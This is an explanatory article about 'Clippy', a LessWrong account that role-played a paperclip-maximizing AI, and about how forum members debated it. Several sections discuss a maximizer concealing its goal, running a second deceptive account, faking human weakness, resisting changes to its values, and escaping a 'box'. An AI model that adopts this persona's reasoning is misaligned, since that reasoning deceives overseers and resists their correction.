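# How LessWrong members received the Clippy role-play account

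## What was the Clippy account, and what did it do on LessWrong?

Clippy was an account on the internet forum LessWrong that posted, from about 2010 to 2013, in the character of an AI whose only goal was to increase the number of paperclips. It argued about ethics and decision theory, asked how to earn money, looked for somewhere to live and thanked people for buying stationery. Other members recognized the character because they had long used such an AI as a stock example of how advanced AI could go wrong.

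### The forum and the thought experiment

LessWrong opened in 2009 as an offshoot of Overcoming Bias, a blog where the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote. Its 2010 banner described it as "a community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality". Risk from advanced AI was one of its central subjects. Members published articles, called top-level posts, and argued about them in nested comments. Topics too minor for an article went into open threads. One of these, *Open Thread* (CronoDAS, 2010), began on 16 February 2010 and received 857 comments.

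The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a charity concerned with AI risk and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hosted and maintained LessWrong. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the institute, which found recruits and donors among the forum's members. The audience for a joke about dangerous AI on the site therefore included people who worked on the problem or paid for the work.

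Every comment had a score in points, its upvotes minus its downvotes, and an account's karma was the sum of the scores on everything it had posted. A newcomer needed a certain amount of karma to publish a top-level post. TimFreeman, a member who commented in CronoDAS's thread in May 2011, had seen similar features on Digg and Slashdot. Voters did not share a clear idea of what a vote meant. One participant in *Open Thread February 2010 Part 2* (2010) asked how people decided what to upvote, having inferred from the scores on their own comments that most voters used different criteria.

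A paperclip maximizer is an imagined AI whose only terminal value, the one thing it wants for its own sake, is that there be as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published an early version in 2003, in which a superintelligent machine with this goal turns first the Earth and then growing stretches of space into paperclip factories. It bears people no malice, and they matter to it only as a help, a hindrance or a supply of material. LessWrong members called a powerful AI whose goals conflict with human values an unfriendly AI, and the paperclip maximizer was their favorite example.

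The example rests on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If the thesis is right, a paperclip-making machine gets better at making paperclips as it becomes more intelligent, without drifting toward human morality. Bostrom named the thesis in a 2012 paper, about two years after Clippy began acting it out.

The account's name has a less philosophical source, the Office Assistant that Microsoft shipped with Office in 1997. This animated paperclip interrupted users with remarks such as "It looks like you're writing a letter." Sinofsky and Chen (2019) note in *Clippy* that the company insists on the official name "Clippit", though hardly anybody uses it, and that it formally retired the character in April 2011. The two Clippys therefore overlapped for about a year. Some of the account's early comments borrowed from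 the Microsoft character, and at least one member who otherwise enjoyed the joke wanted it to drop that part in favor of ethical subtleties and hints about scrap metal.

### The persona

The fullest statement of the character is *User:Clippy*, a set of questions and answers on LessWrong's wiki. In it, Clippy denies being a human or a joke. Asked whether the author might be a person who sincerely believes that he or she is a paperclip maximizer, Clippy replies, "Not with probability above epsilon", using the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity.

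Clippy defines a paperclip as a metal wire, bent inward three times, that can hold several standard sheets of paper together at an edge without damaging them. The last condition sets a minimum size and strength. Without it, a maximizer could raise its count by dividing the same metal into ever smaller clips, which Clippy explicitly rules out. Loopholes like this are a common difficulty in specifying goals for machines.

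Clippy rates its own intelligence as far above that of humans but below the level needed to "FOOM", the forum's slang for an AI rapidly improving itself into a superintelligence. As evidence, it cites the share of its resources that it devotes to making paperclips, a test by which a physicist who makes none would count as unintelligent.

The rest of the page describes Clippy as a metal-based machine that talks to others of its kind in a language called CLIP. It operates a stocky, male humanoid robot that could pass for 24 to 35 years old if not inspected closely, and it moves paperclips to a "safe zone", where nothing can unbend them. The page also sets rules of usage. Any paperclip maximizer is a "clippy" in lower case, plural "clippys", and the capital is reserved for this one. A public encryption key, with an encoded creation date of 27 April 2011, is included for awarding positive and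 negative "Clippy points".

The character sorted people into good and bad humans by a single standard. *All of Clippy's Comments + Replies*, a running list of what the account wrote, has several variations on the phrase "you're a good human", addressed to someone who had bought paperclips, someone who had drawn a correct inference and someone who had answered politely when they could have voted the comment down. The character also divided objects into paperclips and "anti-paperclips". Anti-paperclips included everything that was not a paperclip, as well as some paperclips, such as one designed to unbend or one used to short-circuit a paperclip factory.

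The humor came mostly from taking this standard to its logical conclusions. When asked what stopped it from murdering a person it disliked, Clippy answered that the person might still be able to improve paperclip production. If it killed someone and then discovered that the victim would have been useful, it said, without expressing regret in the usual sense, that it would review the reasoning behind the killing and adjust its rules of thumb, provided the change did not lose too many paperclips elsewhere.

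Other comments were closer to the forum's usual discussions and would have made sense without the character. Clippy argued, for example, that paperclip maximizers would resist "wireheading", in which an agent tampers with its own sensors so that they show success. Clippy reasoned that such an agent cares about actual paperclips, so it discounts a reading it knows to be corrupt. A member posting as private_messaging asked how the agent is supposed to define the true state of the world in the first place.

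Clippy turned challenges to the pretense into more role-play. When another user claimed to be a dedicated paperclipper, Clippy demanded proof, saying that you can't just "create an account, claim to be a Paperclipper ...". It denied being the member Wei Dai, but added that one would expect Wei Dai to deny it. The user someonewrongonthenet wrote that Clippy's existence was amusing but that novelty accounts, which post in character as a running joke, could lower the quality of discussion if they spread. Clippy replied with the same sentence, changing "existence" to "account name".

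### What the account posted

The first firm date for Clippy comes from *Open Thread February 2010 Part 2*, dated 16 February 2010. Somebody remarked there that Clippy was three points of karma short of being able to write a top-level post, which seemed "both depressing, awesome and strangely fitting for this community". Clippy must already have been posting for some time to have collected most of the votes it needed. Another participant looked forward to the first successful unboxing of a paperclip maximizer, a reference to the worry that a dangerous AI kept in a sealed "box" would talk its way out. The thread also contains an unsigned complaint, very much in Clippy's style, that the site favored human values over those of "other sentient beings". The reply parodied the Office Assistant: "Hi there. It looks like you're speaking out of ignorance".

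Clippy did get its posting rights, and its profile lists six top-level posts. The order below is the order in which they appeared.

The earliest was a proposal for a non-human enforcer. Clippy argued that people waste a great deal of effort showing one another that they are trustworthy. Saying so isn't enough, because a cheat would say the same. Laws and gossip are of limited help because cheats adapt to them, so an hour spent on looking honest is about equally persuasive whether or not the person is honest. Clippy proposed a central register where people would commit themselves to a cooperative way of making decisions and accept a stated punishment for breaking the commitment. Cryptographic signatures would let any two strangers check each other's entries, and each could refuse to cooperate with a person who had none. The enforcer had to be immune to human deception and status. A provably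 accurate AI with no off switch would do, but none existed, so Clippy offered to do the job. It asked for $50,000 to cover the whole user base, the same sum for which a member named Kevin had agreed to make it an enormous mass of paperclips. Clippy closed by asking anyone who found the offer unappealing why others should believe their signals.

Next came a two-sentence query about an outage, in which Clippy reported that it had tried to "pull up this internet" without success.

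The third post, "Making money with Bitcoin?", has found readers outside LessWrong. Clippy wrote that humans kept telling it that literally making money was not approved of, but that this method seemed legal and needed only computing time. The discussion was under way by 25 February 2011, the date in *Wei Dai clarifies his connection to Bitcoin and begins mining* (2011). Few people were following Bitcoin then, but the post drew a reply from Wei Dai, who had described a forerunner called b-money in 1998 and whom Clippy took for a leading figure in the Bitcoin world. Dai answered in a friendly way that he had only published a similar idea, which Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, had reinvented independently and credited afterward. He also said that anyone who valued a bitcoin at 25 dollars should simply buy some, since the price was under 2 dollars, and that the thread had prompted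 him to buy a graphics card and start mining. Clippy hinted at a faster way of doing the underlying computation but declined to explain it.

In "Help me transition to human society!" Clippy announced that it had learned and saved enough to place its robot among people. It wanted a job and a cheap room in a large American or Canadian city with an active LessWrong meetup, preferably shared with someone who knew it from the site. It said it could supply "believable credentials" for an engineering degree. Many members played along. One asked whether cutlery and cooking pots would be safe around the robot, and whether it could cope with a cat. Clippy offered a cash deposit equal to the replacement cost of every metal object in the home, forfeit if anything went missing, and said the robot understood cat psychology. Another member, who claimed to run a plant that melted paperclips down for cars,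 invited Clippy to apply for a vacancy. Someone else asked whether it was maximizing the total number of paperclips or their average density, and what it would do if the universe turned out to be infinite and the sums had no definite value. Members also argued under the post about whether Clippy was a troll.

In a short follow-up, "Update on my efforts to integrate into human society", Clippy reported that two members had written privately to discuss arrangements, but withheld their names.

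The last of the six was a puzzle in decision theory. Clippy presented it as a variant of counterfactual mugging, a problem in which a reliable predictor asks you for money after a coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, the predictor would have rewarded you, but only if you are the kind of person who pays when asked. In Clippy's version, a being named Clipmega can reveal better ways to make paperclips, and it decides whether to do so by predicting what it will get back. The amount at issue is a million paperclips. Once the methods are out, people can use them without contributing anything. A group called the Alphas could supply the whole amount themselves, but they plan to spread the contribution among those who benefit. Clippy warned readers to answer carefully, because it would explain the implications only once "the known dumb humans are on record".

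Commenters took the puzzle seriously. One proposed that the Alphas pay at once and recover the cost through a tiny tax on everybody, because a scheme relying on scattered contributions might raise too little or too much. JGWeissman disputed the classification, arguing that the puzzle was closer to another standard problem, Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. In that problem, a predictor has already filled two boxes based on its forecast of your choice, and you can see what is inside. Clippy maintained that the two problems have the same structure. JGWeissman answered that they cannot, because timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky had developed, leads to cooperation in one and refusal to pay in the other.

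One member put Clippy's karma at over 2,000 by the time of the request for help and took that as a sign of the community's support. Another objected that people upvote far more often than they downvote, so a high total mostly reflects how long an account has been around. Clippy once asked to exchange its karma for dollars or, if that wasn't possible, to get a loan. It kept commenting until about 2013, usually in a line or two.

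Some members praised the account as a lively lesson about minds that do not share human values. Others called it noise or trolling, or objected that a polite, talkative paperclip maximizer gave a misleading picture of dangerous AI.

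## What did its admirers think Clippy taught?

Most of the praise for Clippy was for its entertainment value. Members called the account funny or said they had grown fond of it, and only some also suggested that anyone had learned from it.

### Funny and endearing

The warmest comments appear under *The “show, don’t tell” nature of argument*, a post that was online by 24 March 2010. Its thesis was that telling people your opinion rests on sound reasoning should hardly move them, any more than telling them you are honest. Clippy asked whether this meant that nobody had believed one of its comments about itself and, if so, why that comment had eight points. One reader, who admired the writing, declared their love for Clippy because its comments were "brilliant and witty" and made them laugh. Another had become attached to the character because of its "all-around adorable behavior" and offered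 it the metal from their empty food cans.

Many of the jokes were reassurances that weren't reassuring. In the Bitcoin thread of February 2011, Clippy promised not to turn anybody into paperclips. When someone asked why not, it explained that it hadn't meant it would refuse a volunteer. A member there suggested that Clippy was an internet troll, and another objected that most trolls don't pay nearly as much "rent in entertainment value". That objection defends the account's presence on the site because it was entertaining, and it would hold even if the jokes had no point.

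One participant in the March thread gave Clippy serious advice about trust. The member reasoned that Clippy evidently wanted people to think well of it, so it would probably behave well when that required little sacrifice. But they had no idea how Clippy weighed such sacrifices and would not rely on it for anything important. When Clippy asked why they were taking the trouble to help, they answered that it came across as a rather autistic human, and that they, being autistic too, tended to go out of their way for such people. They added that they would have overruled the impulse if they hadn't been certain that a human was playing the part.

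The same member thought that bystanders also benefited, because Clippy asked about social rules that most people follow without stating them. Stating the rules made it easier to understand them and to notice where people applied them irrationally. The member was claiming that the account was educational, though what it taught was about human behavior and had little to do with machines.

### Murder, children and doughnuts

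The exchange about murder in the running list of Clippy's comments shows the difference between terminal values and instrumental ones, which people hold only for what they lead to. Clippy had only an instrumental reason to spare a person it disliked, namely that the person might still be useful. Its answer gives human life no value of its own, so Clippy would have no reason to spare people once it was sure they weren't useful. Most humans have instrumental reasons not to kill too, such as fear of prison, but they would usually hold back even if they were certain of getting away with it.

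The questioner, delighted to hear from "one of the most well-loved LW celebrities", thought the difference was smaller than it looked. On this view, people avoid killing because they would feel bad afterward, and feeling bad is what failing at a goal is like for a human. Clippy's expectation of losing paperclips would then be the same as dread, and its discovery of a loss the same as regret. The theory may explain how a goal moves someone to act, but it leaves out what the goal is about. Someone who regrets a killing usually regrets it for the victim's sake, while the review of its reasoning that Clippy promised concerned only the lost paperclips.

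A longer exchange in February 2010 began when Clippy asked which pronouns to use for other members. After a long explanation of why people care, Clippy said it had thought of calling everybody "they". The plural would imply that there were several copies of each person, which it assumed everyone wanted, as it did. A member replied that most people would prefer half-copies (meaning children), each of which is also half a copy of someone they are fond of.

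Clippy doubted that people want half-copies of themselves. For most of history nobody knew about DNA, so nobody knew that a child is, in a sense, half a copy of a parent. People enjoyed sex and enjoyed helping the children who resulted, and Clippy called both feelings "paperclippy". These acts copied genes, but that wasn't why people did them. When the member pointed out that parents have always noticed a family resemblance, Clippy answered that resemblance isn't copying. A paperclip is made of bendy metal wire, as Clippy is, but Clippy doesn't think of it as a part-copy of itself.

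Another participant argued that desires need not be conscious, and that early humans behaved as though they wanted to copy their genes. The answer was that a desire can serve to bring something about without being a desire for that thing. Natural selection favored creatures with certain motives because those motives spread genes, but it doesn't follow that spreading genes was one of the motives.

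The objector brought up Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its scoring function was based on things like promoting pawns, castling and the mobility of pieces, so by Clippy's logic winning wasn't its goal, which the objector thought absurd. The other side proposed testing whether a desire survives when its effect is taken away. People who use contraception still want sex, so the desire must be for something other than offspring. The objector replied that by this test a child doesn't really want a doughnut, since stimulating a few nerves would produce much the same result. Somebody answered that the child wants to eat the doughnut and would still want to if sweetener replaced the sugar. The child doesn't want to store calories, and storing calories is the counterpart of copying genes.

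The objector's last example was the millions of people who go to fertility clinics, who plainly want to procreate. This misses Clippy's point, since Clippy had agreed that people want children. Couples who insist on a genetically related child when they could adopt would be a better counterexample, at least for people who know some biology. The Deep Blue comparison is harder to dismiss, but it shows why the distinction matters for AI. A process that selects a system for its results may produce a system with a different goal, and writers on AI risk now regularly use evolution and contraception to illustrate this.

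The idea was already familiar on the forum. One participant reminded Clippy that humans are "adaptation executors", meaning that they act on evolved habits rather than pursue evolution's "goal". Clippy gave people who knew the principle a reason to argue it through with someone who found human reproduction puzzling.

The same participant also explained why Clippy's wish for copies differed from the human wish for children. Clippy's copies would share its values and make more paperclips, whereas even an exact human clone might grow up to want something different, and a single person's values change over a lifetime. Clippy asked why humans didn't alter themselves so that their copies had to agree with them. The participant replied that nobody knew how, and that many people wouldn't want to, because they welcome some changes in their values and call them "personal growth". A paperclip maximizer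 would count any such change as a loss.

### Values that nobody argues with

The most explicit defense of the persona came in September 2010, from a defender who thought that people put too much social pressure on one another. The defender said Clippy could sometimes avoid "expecting other people's utility function to be subject to debate". A utility function measures how much an agent wants each possible outcome. When a doubter asked for examples of the pressure, the defender told them to search the site for the word "should" or to look at arguments for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them.

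The doubter replied that humans don't have utility functions but values and goals, which are open to debate, and believed that most of the forum agreed. The defender then distinguished between telling people that their values are bad and talking as if it were up to you what their values are, which ignores the boundary between one agent and another. The defender wrote that nobody expects Clippy to stop caring about paperclips because someone else says so, and that in this way members showed Clippy more respect than a low-status human could expect. The doubter thanked the defender and said that this helped to explain why some people valued Clippy more than the doubter did, adding that they had rarely been involved in that sort of thing.

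The two positions are compatible. Argument can change human values, partly because people hold many values and are unsure how to rank them. Clippy is played as a character with only one final goal, which no argument can change. Members could easily respect that goal because nothing depended on it, but a real maximizer with such a goal would be dangerous because no one could argue it into changing course.

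Someone had already asked, in an unsigned complaint about the site's bias toward human values in *Open Thread February 2010 Part 2*, why people didn't also favor "white people's values" if being human was a good enough reason to favor human ones. The complaint led at least one member to state openly a preference that usually went unstated. This member replied that the site did lean toward a subset of human values, roughly those of the Enlightenment, and that they were happy to put their own values ahead of conflicting ones.

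In a similar exchange, in a thread about a father's attitude to death, a member offered Clippy a theory about people who insist that someone else really wants something when that person denies it. The member suspected that the person insisting usually wants the thing, is uneasy about it, and is looking for company. The member declined to say whether paperclip maximizers did the same.

### What counts as a paperclip?

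In March 2010 Clippy announced that it would comment infrequently because it was adjusting its values. A member named h-H had pointed it to other models of paperclip, and it had to work out what it thought of them. One participant responded by asking a series of careful questions, while noting that Clippy was "almost certainly just a clever person engaged in a whimsical troll".

This participant took the puzzle seriously because some people expected AI to be safe by default. They thought that values are objective, that smarter minds understand the good better, and that advanced minds will therefore come to cooperate. The participant saw the same optimism among Russian astronomers who wanted to send messages to aliens. According to an essay by the science-fiction writer David Brin, these astronomers assumed that any advanced civilization must be altruistic. The participant thought it incautious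 to rely on this view when building AI, but wasn't certain that it was false in the very long run. If it were true, the orthogonality thesis would fail, and even a paperclip maximizer might reason its way toward human values.

The participant suggested how that might happen. Perhaps paperclips matter because of some abstract "clippyness", such as being structured metal that keeps valuable information in order. If metal is loosely defined as any element heavier than hydrogen, a human brain with a good memory might have more clippyness than an ordinary paperclip. A maximizer that accepted this would have a reason to protect brains.

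Clippy pointed out that helium is heavier than hydrogen and isn't metallic. Then it reversed the argument, saying that humans like to reshape nature and often put this ahead of staying alive, so they should see the conversion of the whole universe into standard paperclips as the height of humanness. When Clippy asked whether this was convincing, the participant said no and complained that Clippy had asked nothing about their actual preferences and had started from dubious assumptions that happened to lead to its own goal. Clippy replied that it could say the same of the argument about brains. An interpretation of someone's values is suspect when it reaches the conclusion the interpreter wanted, whichever side offers it.

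Clippy answered the participant's questions. It gave odds of about one in a million that someone would design a paperclip it cared about more than any existing one. It said it would not mind if paper disappeared, as long as there was equipment to predict whether a clip could hold paper. It also said that it was not a paperclip itself, but that it would have a duty to become as many paperclips as possible once it had used up everything else.

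Clippy also described how it resolved conflicts among its values. It identified the part of itself where a change would lose the most utility, averaged over possible changes by probability, and resisted changing that part most. If that part gave no clear answer in a new case, Clippy made the smallest revision that would settle it, guided by the shortest rule that could have produced its existing judgments. This resembles what philosophers call the search for reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and judgments until they fit together. So far the method had produced the rule against damaging the paper and a rule that the radius of each internal bend must be more than half the clip's minimum width. Clippy asked in passing whether humans did something different.

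The participant had also asked Clippy how much further information would be worth to it. Clippy disputed the textbook principle that information, since people can ignore it, never has negative value. It argued that you are better off not hearing a threat, because the person making it can't expect you to give in to something you haven't heard. Someone replied that it would be better still to hear the threat without the other person finding out, which means the problem is the other person knowing that you have the information.

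### Was it an AI or a person?

Members also used Clippy to practice weighing evidence. Around 2011, it asked why people thought it was a natural intelligence imitating an AI rather than a real AI. One member replied that, as far as they knew, nobody could yet build an AI capable of such conversations. That premise no longer holds, because chatbots can now have them. The member also ruled out aliens, because there were no credible reports of contact, and any organization able to keep contact secret could also have kept Clippy off the forum. By contrast, the member said, many humans were willing and able to play a paperclip maximizer, and Clippy had done nothing that a fairly intelligent person with internet access couldn't do.

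Clippy answered that organizations keep such projects secret, so the member might not have heard of one. It pointed to its $50,000 deal with Kevin, who had 50 years to deliver the paperclips, and asked what likelihood ratio members assigned to that. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If the prior odds that Clippy was an AI were one to a million, and the deal was a hundred times more likely if it was an AI than if it was not, the odds would rise only to one to ten thousand.

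One member separated two questions that Clippy had combined. Spending a large sum on more paperclips than any human could need would be strong evidence that someone was a paperclip maximizer, but much weaker evidence that the maximizer was a machine. The member had never heard of a human who wanted nothing but paperclips, but wouldn't rule one out, since brain injuries produce some very odd behavior. The first skeptic distrusted the evidence, since anyone can make a claim and Kevin could lie about having received the money. Clippy suggested asking someone else whether a clippy had given $1,000 to SIAI, and warned that assuming any confirmation would be fake was a poor way to keep beliefs accurate.

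Another skeptic thought it would be a strange coincidence for an AI to be about as clever as a clever human at everything, because machines tend to be much worse or much better than people at a task and rarely stay near the human level for long. The skeptic's example was chess, where the top computers and top grandmasters were roughly equal only from about 1996 to the early 2000s, and even then the computers were stronger in tactics and weaker in long-term strategy. A second member thought the relevant period was longer, from the late 1970s until just after 2000, when computers could beat most players but still sometimes lost to the best. A machine might therefore spend decades within the human range. This member added that Clippy made mistakes in reasoning and was naive about social conventions, which suggested uneven abilities.

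The naivety could equally well have been an act. In the comments on *Help me transition to human society*, one member said that a maximizer written by Yudkowsky would have seemed much less human.

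## Did the role-play give a false picture of dangerous AI?

On 22 July 2010 Clippy wrote that it didn't want to become a "horrible robot" that did not truly care about paperclips. Yudkowsky answered that this showed Clippy was pretending, because a paperclip maximizer is a "ghostless device".

Yudkowsky had been arguing since 2008 against the common picture of AI as a ghost inside the machine that reads the program and decides whether to follow it. In his view there is only the program. A maximizer calculates how many paperclips each possible action would lead to and takes the action with the highest number. Whether it cares sincerely plays no part in that calculation, so it has no reason to worry, as people do, that its caring is insincere.

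One of Clippy's two answers was that it was concerned about future paperclip counts. If it turned into a machine that cared less, there would be fewer paperclips, and a maximizer can object to that without having a ghost. This argument is sound, and it is important in AI risk because an agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist changes to that goal. But it doesn't account for everything Clippy had written. If the horrible robot would make exactly as many paperclips as Clippy while caring about none of them, a maximizer should be indifferent between the two, so the word "truly" would make no difference to it.

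The other answer was that humans have no ghost inside them either. Human brains are physical systems, and they produce talk about true caring all the time, so the lack of a ghost doesn't rule out a machine doing the same. Clippy still needed a reason why a paperclip maximizer in particular would talk that way.

A member called cousin_it defended the role-play by arguing that faking human weakness would be a sound strategy for a maximizer. This blocks Yudkowsky's inference, because a phrase that plays no part in the machine's own reasoning may still affect readers in a way that serves its goals. But the same defense would excuse any line, since a maximizer could sound either mechanical or human. Someone who read the account to learn how such a mind works would see only how it presents itself to people.

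### Worried, bothered and evil

In the thread about a father's attitude to death, Clippy said it used emotional words in a stripped-down sense. "X is worried about Y" meant that X was devoting a lot of its thinking to how to change Y. To show that it hadn't made this up on the spot, it linked to a comment from more than a year earlier with the same explanation of "bothered". It wanted a more prominent way to explain the convention because it kept having to repeat the explanation.

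A member doubted that there was an easy way to use words like "worried about" without readers taking them in their common sense, and suggested that "preoccupied by" might be better. Clippy objected that ordinary usage had never settled whether such words apply only to humans, since people seldom discuss other minds and also describe nature in emotional terms. Using the words for nonhuman minds is a coherent convention, but it could only help readers who knew about it.

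Members had already disagreed in March 2010 about whether a paperclipper could be evil. One member said that calling it evil was a category error. The member argued that an asteroid that wiped out all life would be bad but not evil, and so would a virus, even one that evil people had engineered. In the member's view, an agent can be evil only if it has some kind of moral machinery that is broken or switched off, and having a goal is not enough. The member had never seen it implied that Clippy felt happy about making paperclips, or that it judged others for not caring about them.

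That fits the machine in the thought experiment better than it fits the account, which sorted people into good and bad humans and later called a doubter a bigot. Another member judged the account by its behavior and saw a villain rather than an indifferent optimizer. This member reasoned that anything that talks and interacts like a person is a person, that people can be evil, and that "this clippy is an evil person".

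### A pledge that pledged nothing

Clippy claimed to be far more intelligent than humans, but its logic was sometimes poor. The best-documented case is the pledge of cooperation that each person was to make in its post offering to act as an enforcer. A critic shortened the pledge to "P if and only if (Q if and only if P)", where P means that the speaker cooperates and Q means that the listener does.

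An "if and only if" statement is true when its two parts are both true or both false. Suppose Ann makes the pledge to Bob. If Bob will cooperate, the part in parentheses is true exactly when Ann cooperates, so the pledge reduces to "Ann cooperates if and only if Ann cooperates", which is true whatever she does. If Bob won't cooperate, the part in parentheses is true exactly when Ann doesn't cooperate, so the pledge reduces to "Ann cooperates if and only if Ann doesn't cooperate", which is false whatever she does. The pledge is therefore equivalent to "Bob will cooperate" and commits Ann to nothing.

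Clippy replied that the pledge followed causal rules, not logical ones. Someone who confused the two, it said, might see a clippy haphazardly making paperclips and conclude that a paperclip truck had overturned. It admitted that calling the formula a causal network had been imprecise, and explained that each party's action should depend on what that party reliably expects of the other. The critic then offered a repaired version that kept the idea behind the pledge, in which Ann cooperates if and only if she expects that Bob will cooperate if and only if he expects her to. Expectations can be wrong, so "Ann cooperates" and "Bob expects Ann to cooperate" are different statements and no longer cancel out.

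The critic, whom another participant called Tyrrell, took Clippy's muddled reasoning as evidence against a theory that Yudkowsky was using Clippy to test the forum. The critic argued that Yudkowsky would have worried about readers copying the sloppy reasoning, and that the bad reasoners in his fiction set out their mistakes so clearly that readers can almost find the line where they go wrong, whereas it was hard to tell what Clippy was thinking at all. Others supplied examples from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

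The member who thought a Yudkowsky character would have seemed less human made a similar complaint, and explained that it was about the cleverness of the portrayal, not the poster's intelligence. In the Bitcoin thread, somebody else expected most people at SIAI to be better at demonstrating how a maximizer behaves. These critics knew the theory and found the performance amateurish. Its errors were also misleading, because a muddled maximizer looks easier to outwit than the machine people were worried about.

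### Why would a maximizer tell anyone?

One member argued that, by its own moral standards, Clippy should stop presenting itself as a paperclip maximizer. A machine with the goal of turning everything into paperclips would gain little by announcing this to people who might be able to switch it off. Writers on AI risk usually expect a dangerous AI to hide such a goal until it is too powerful to stop.

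The reply was that Clippy could pose as a maximizer on one account and as a human on another, and use the interaction between them to prepare for its real aim. The critic conceded at once, calling this a far better solution because Clippy could find out by experiment which approach produced more paperclips. The critic perhaps conceded too quickly, because the experiment would set Clippy back if the open account put a forum full of people concerned about AI on their guard. A second account would still explain how Clippy could be open and have a hidden plan.

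The same critic also suggested that Clippy's programmers might have limited it to honest communication. This would be an interesting but incomplete safeguard, because an honest maximizer could still turn people into paperclips after telling them so. The critic wondered whether Clippy would see honesty as good for paperclips or as something like akrasia, the forum's word for acting against one's better judgment. Someone else found it hard to imagine that programmers careful enough to add such a safeguard would then tell the machine to maximize paperclips, and the best guesses were that they worked for a paperclip manufacturer or were running a very strange experiment.

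If a maximizer might lie, its reassurances are weak evidence that it is safe. Clippy and other users joked about this in one exchange. Someone with a suspicious username wrote, "I am not a threat to human values", and was told that a threat would say the same. Clippy denied that it would, but granted that people could reasonably suspect it of lying about this. TheOtherDave then asked whether it would deny that, too.

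### Harmless and cute

Kevin, the member who later made the paperclip deal, was an early critic of playing along. In March 2010 he took the role-play at face value and argued that Clippy was already about as intelligent as a human and could FOOM at any minute, so people should turn it off immediately. He called bargaining with it, or treating it as a person whose existence had value, "extremely, stupidly dangerous". He found it weird that members pretended it was harmless and cute when its values implied that everyone would end up as paperclips. He didn't want a ban, and he recognized that repeatedly insulting Clippy made the game less fun.

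In one thread, a participant called the paperclipper a straw man. They argued that evolution would never produce such a creature and that it would lose to rivals that didn't waste effort on paperclips, so it could matter only if a "singleton", a single agent in control of the world, went bad. Clippy pointed out that it had been designed and had not evolved. An opponent of the straw man argument replied that a maximizer would kill everyone, use whatever resources it needed to remove every threat, and only then turn the rest into paperclips, rather than make paperclips while everyone else built battle cruisers. Another added that even a maximizer that eventually lost to aliens would be very bad for humans in the meantime.

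The opponent had described the danger accurately. Clippy replied that this person understood clippys well enough to be practically one of them, except for the "OFFENSIVE belief that borders on racism" that it would want to destroy humans. The joke depends on that belief being correct. Readers who already knew the thought experiment would see this, but a newcomer might just find Clippy charming.

One member who played along also gave Clippy advice on stealing paperclips. When someone mentioned a school project that was collecting a paperclip for each of eleven million people killed in the Holocaust, Clippy praised the school for keeping so many paperclips safely out of use and asked whether they were insured. The member replied that the memorial's sacredness would protect them better than insurance, and that if anyone did steal them, the news would bring in several times as many. Clippy thanked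 the member for the idea. The member then advised it not to rob the same project twice and to make the theft look like vandalism, and another participant begged people to stop giving the character ideas. The member argued that if Clippy was the kind of being that would do this, it was better to know, and if it was only a character, the conversation had merely broken a few taboos. But the member could have asked what Clippy would do without advising it on how to do it better.

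### A deal for 10^20 kilograms

Kevin said in the Bitcoin thread of February 2011 that he had promised to change his mind if Clippy did something as friendly to humans as paying him $50,000 for paperclips to be made 50 years later. Clippy then agreed to pay him about $50,000 within two years for 10^20 kilograms of paperclips in about 50 years. By the time of the thread, Clippy had reportedly paid $1,000, which went to SIAI.

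The Earth's mass is about 6 × 10^24 kilograms, so Kevin had promised paperclips with a total mass of one 60,000th of the planet's. At the current worldwide rate of roughly 1.9 billion tonnes a year, steelworks would need more than 50 million years to make that much steel. Each dollar bought two trillion tonnes of paperclips. One member had to keep reminding themselves that the amount was in kilograms, not paperclips, and suggested that Clippy ask what would happen if Kevin died early.

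The parties had thought through some details. In its enforcer post, Clippy said that once SIAI's Michael Vassar confirmed the $1,000, Kevin would require only another $48,677.50. The $1,322.50 reduction is exactly what $1,000 would grow to in two years at 15 percent annual interest, so Kevin was apparently giving credit for early payment.

Clippy also tried to buy more. It offered $2,000 within a month for 6 × 10^26 kilograms within 20 years, a hundred times the mass of the Earth, and a member accepted. Kevin called this negligent, because anyone bargaining with Clippy was committing the future resources of all humanity. He also thought it deceptive, since a promise means something only if you can realistically keep it. The member asked how this was lying if Kevin's own promise was not, and said that technology would advance enormously within 20 years. Kevin asked whether the member put the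 chance of success above 50 percent. The member backed down and eventually left Clippy to Kevin. Kevin had promised one six-millionth as much and allowed himself more time, but his offer also depended on technology that didn't exist.

By February 2011, Kevin said he had truly changed his mind. He thought people would generally do better to cooperate with the kinds of superintelligence that are likely to exist, and that paperclip maximizers must be very rare. He reasoned that this Clippy would therefore probably be one of the most successful paperclip maximizers anywhere, if it paid and he delivered. Judging by Clippy's progress so far, he also expected humans to be far more powerful than it in 50 years.

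The payment was weak evidence of friendliness, however. A maximizer with no regard for people would gladly give $50,000 for 10^20 kilograms of paperclips, because it would hardly find a better price. Kevin's confidence about the balance of power also sits badly with his earlier warning. If Clippy could FOOM at any minute, its slow progress up to 2011 said little about the next 50 years. Someone returned to the thread when a fifth of the time had passed, which would be around 2020, to ask whether Kevin had made the first 10^4 kilograms yet. (That is a fifth of the exponent, though nowhere near a fifth of the paperclips.)

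### Was the donation real?

One reader had assumed that Clippy's dollars were like the gold pieces in Dungeons & Dragons. Another replied that Clippy had apparently paid SIAI $1,000 in real money. This reader recalled people at the institute confirming the payment, but allowed that they might be in on the joke. Clippy said the sum was almost all its money, which it had earned through contract jobs on the internet.

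A skeptic in the Bitcoin thread suspected that SIAI was running the account as a publicity stunt, and asked who else would care enough, or be crazy enough, to do it. In that case, the skeptic argued, the money was just circulating within SIAI, and the link offered as proof didn't show that any had left. Kevin answered that someone who claimed to know the truth had told him Clippy had no email address at the institute. The skeptic called this feeble because anybody can get another address, and a second doubter added that a person running such a ruse would avoid using the official one. The member who thought SIAI staff would have played a better maximizer didn't believe the theory either, but mentioned that people there usually used Gmail, which further weakened Kevin's evidence.

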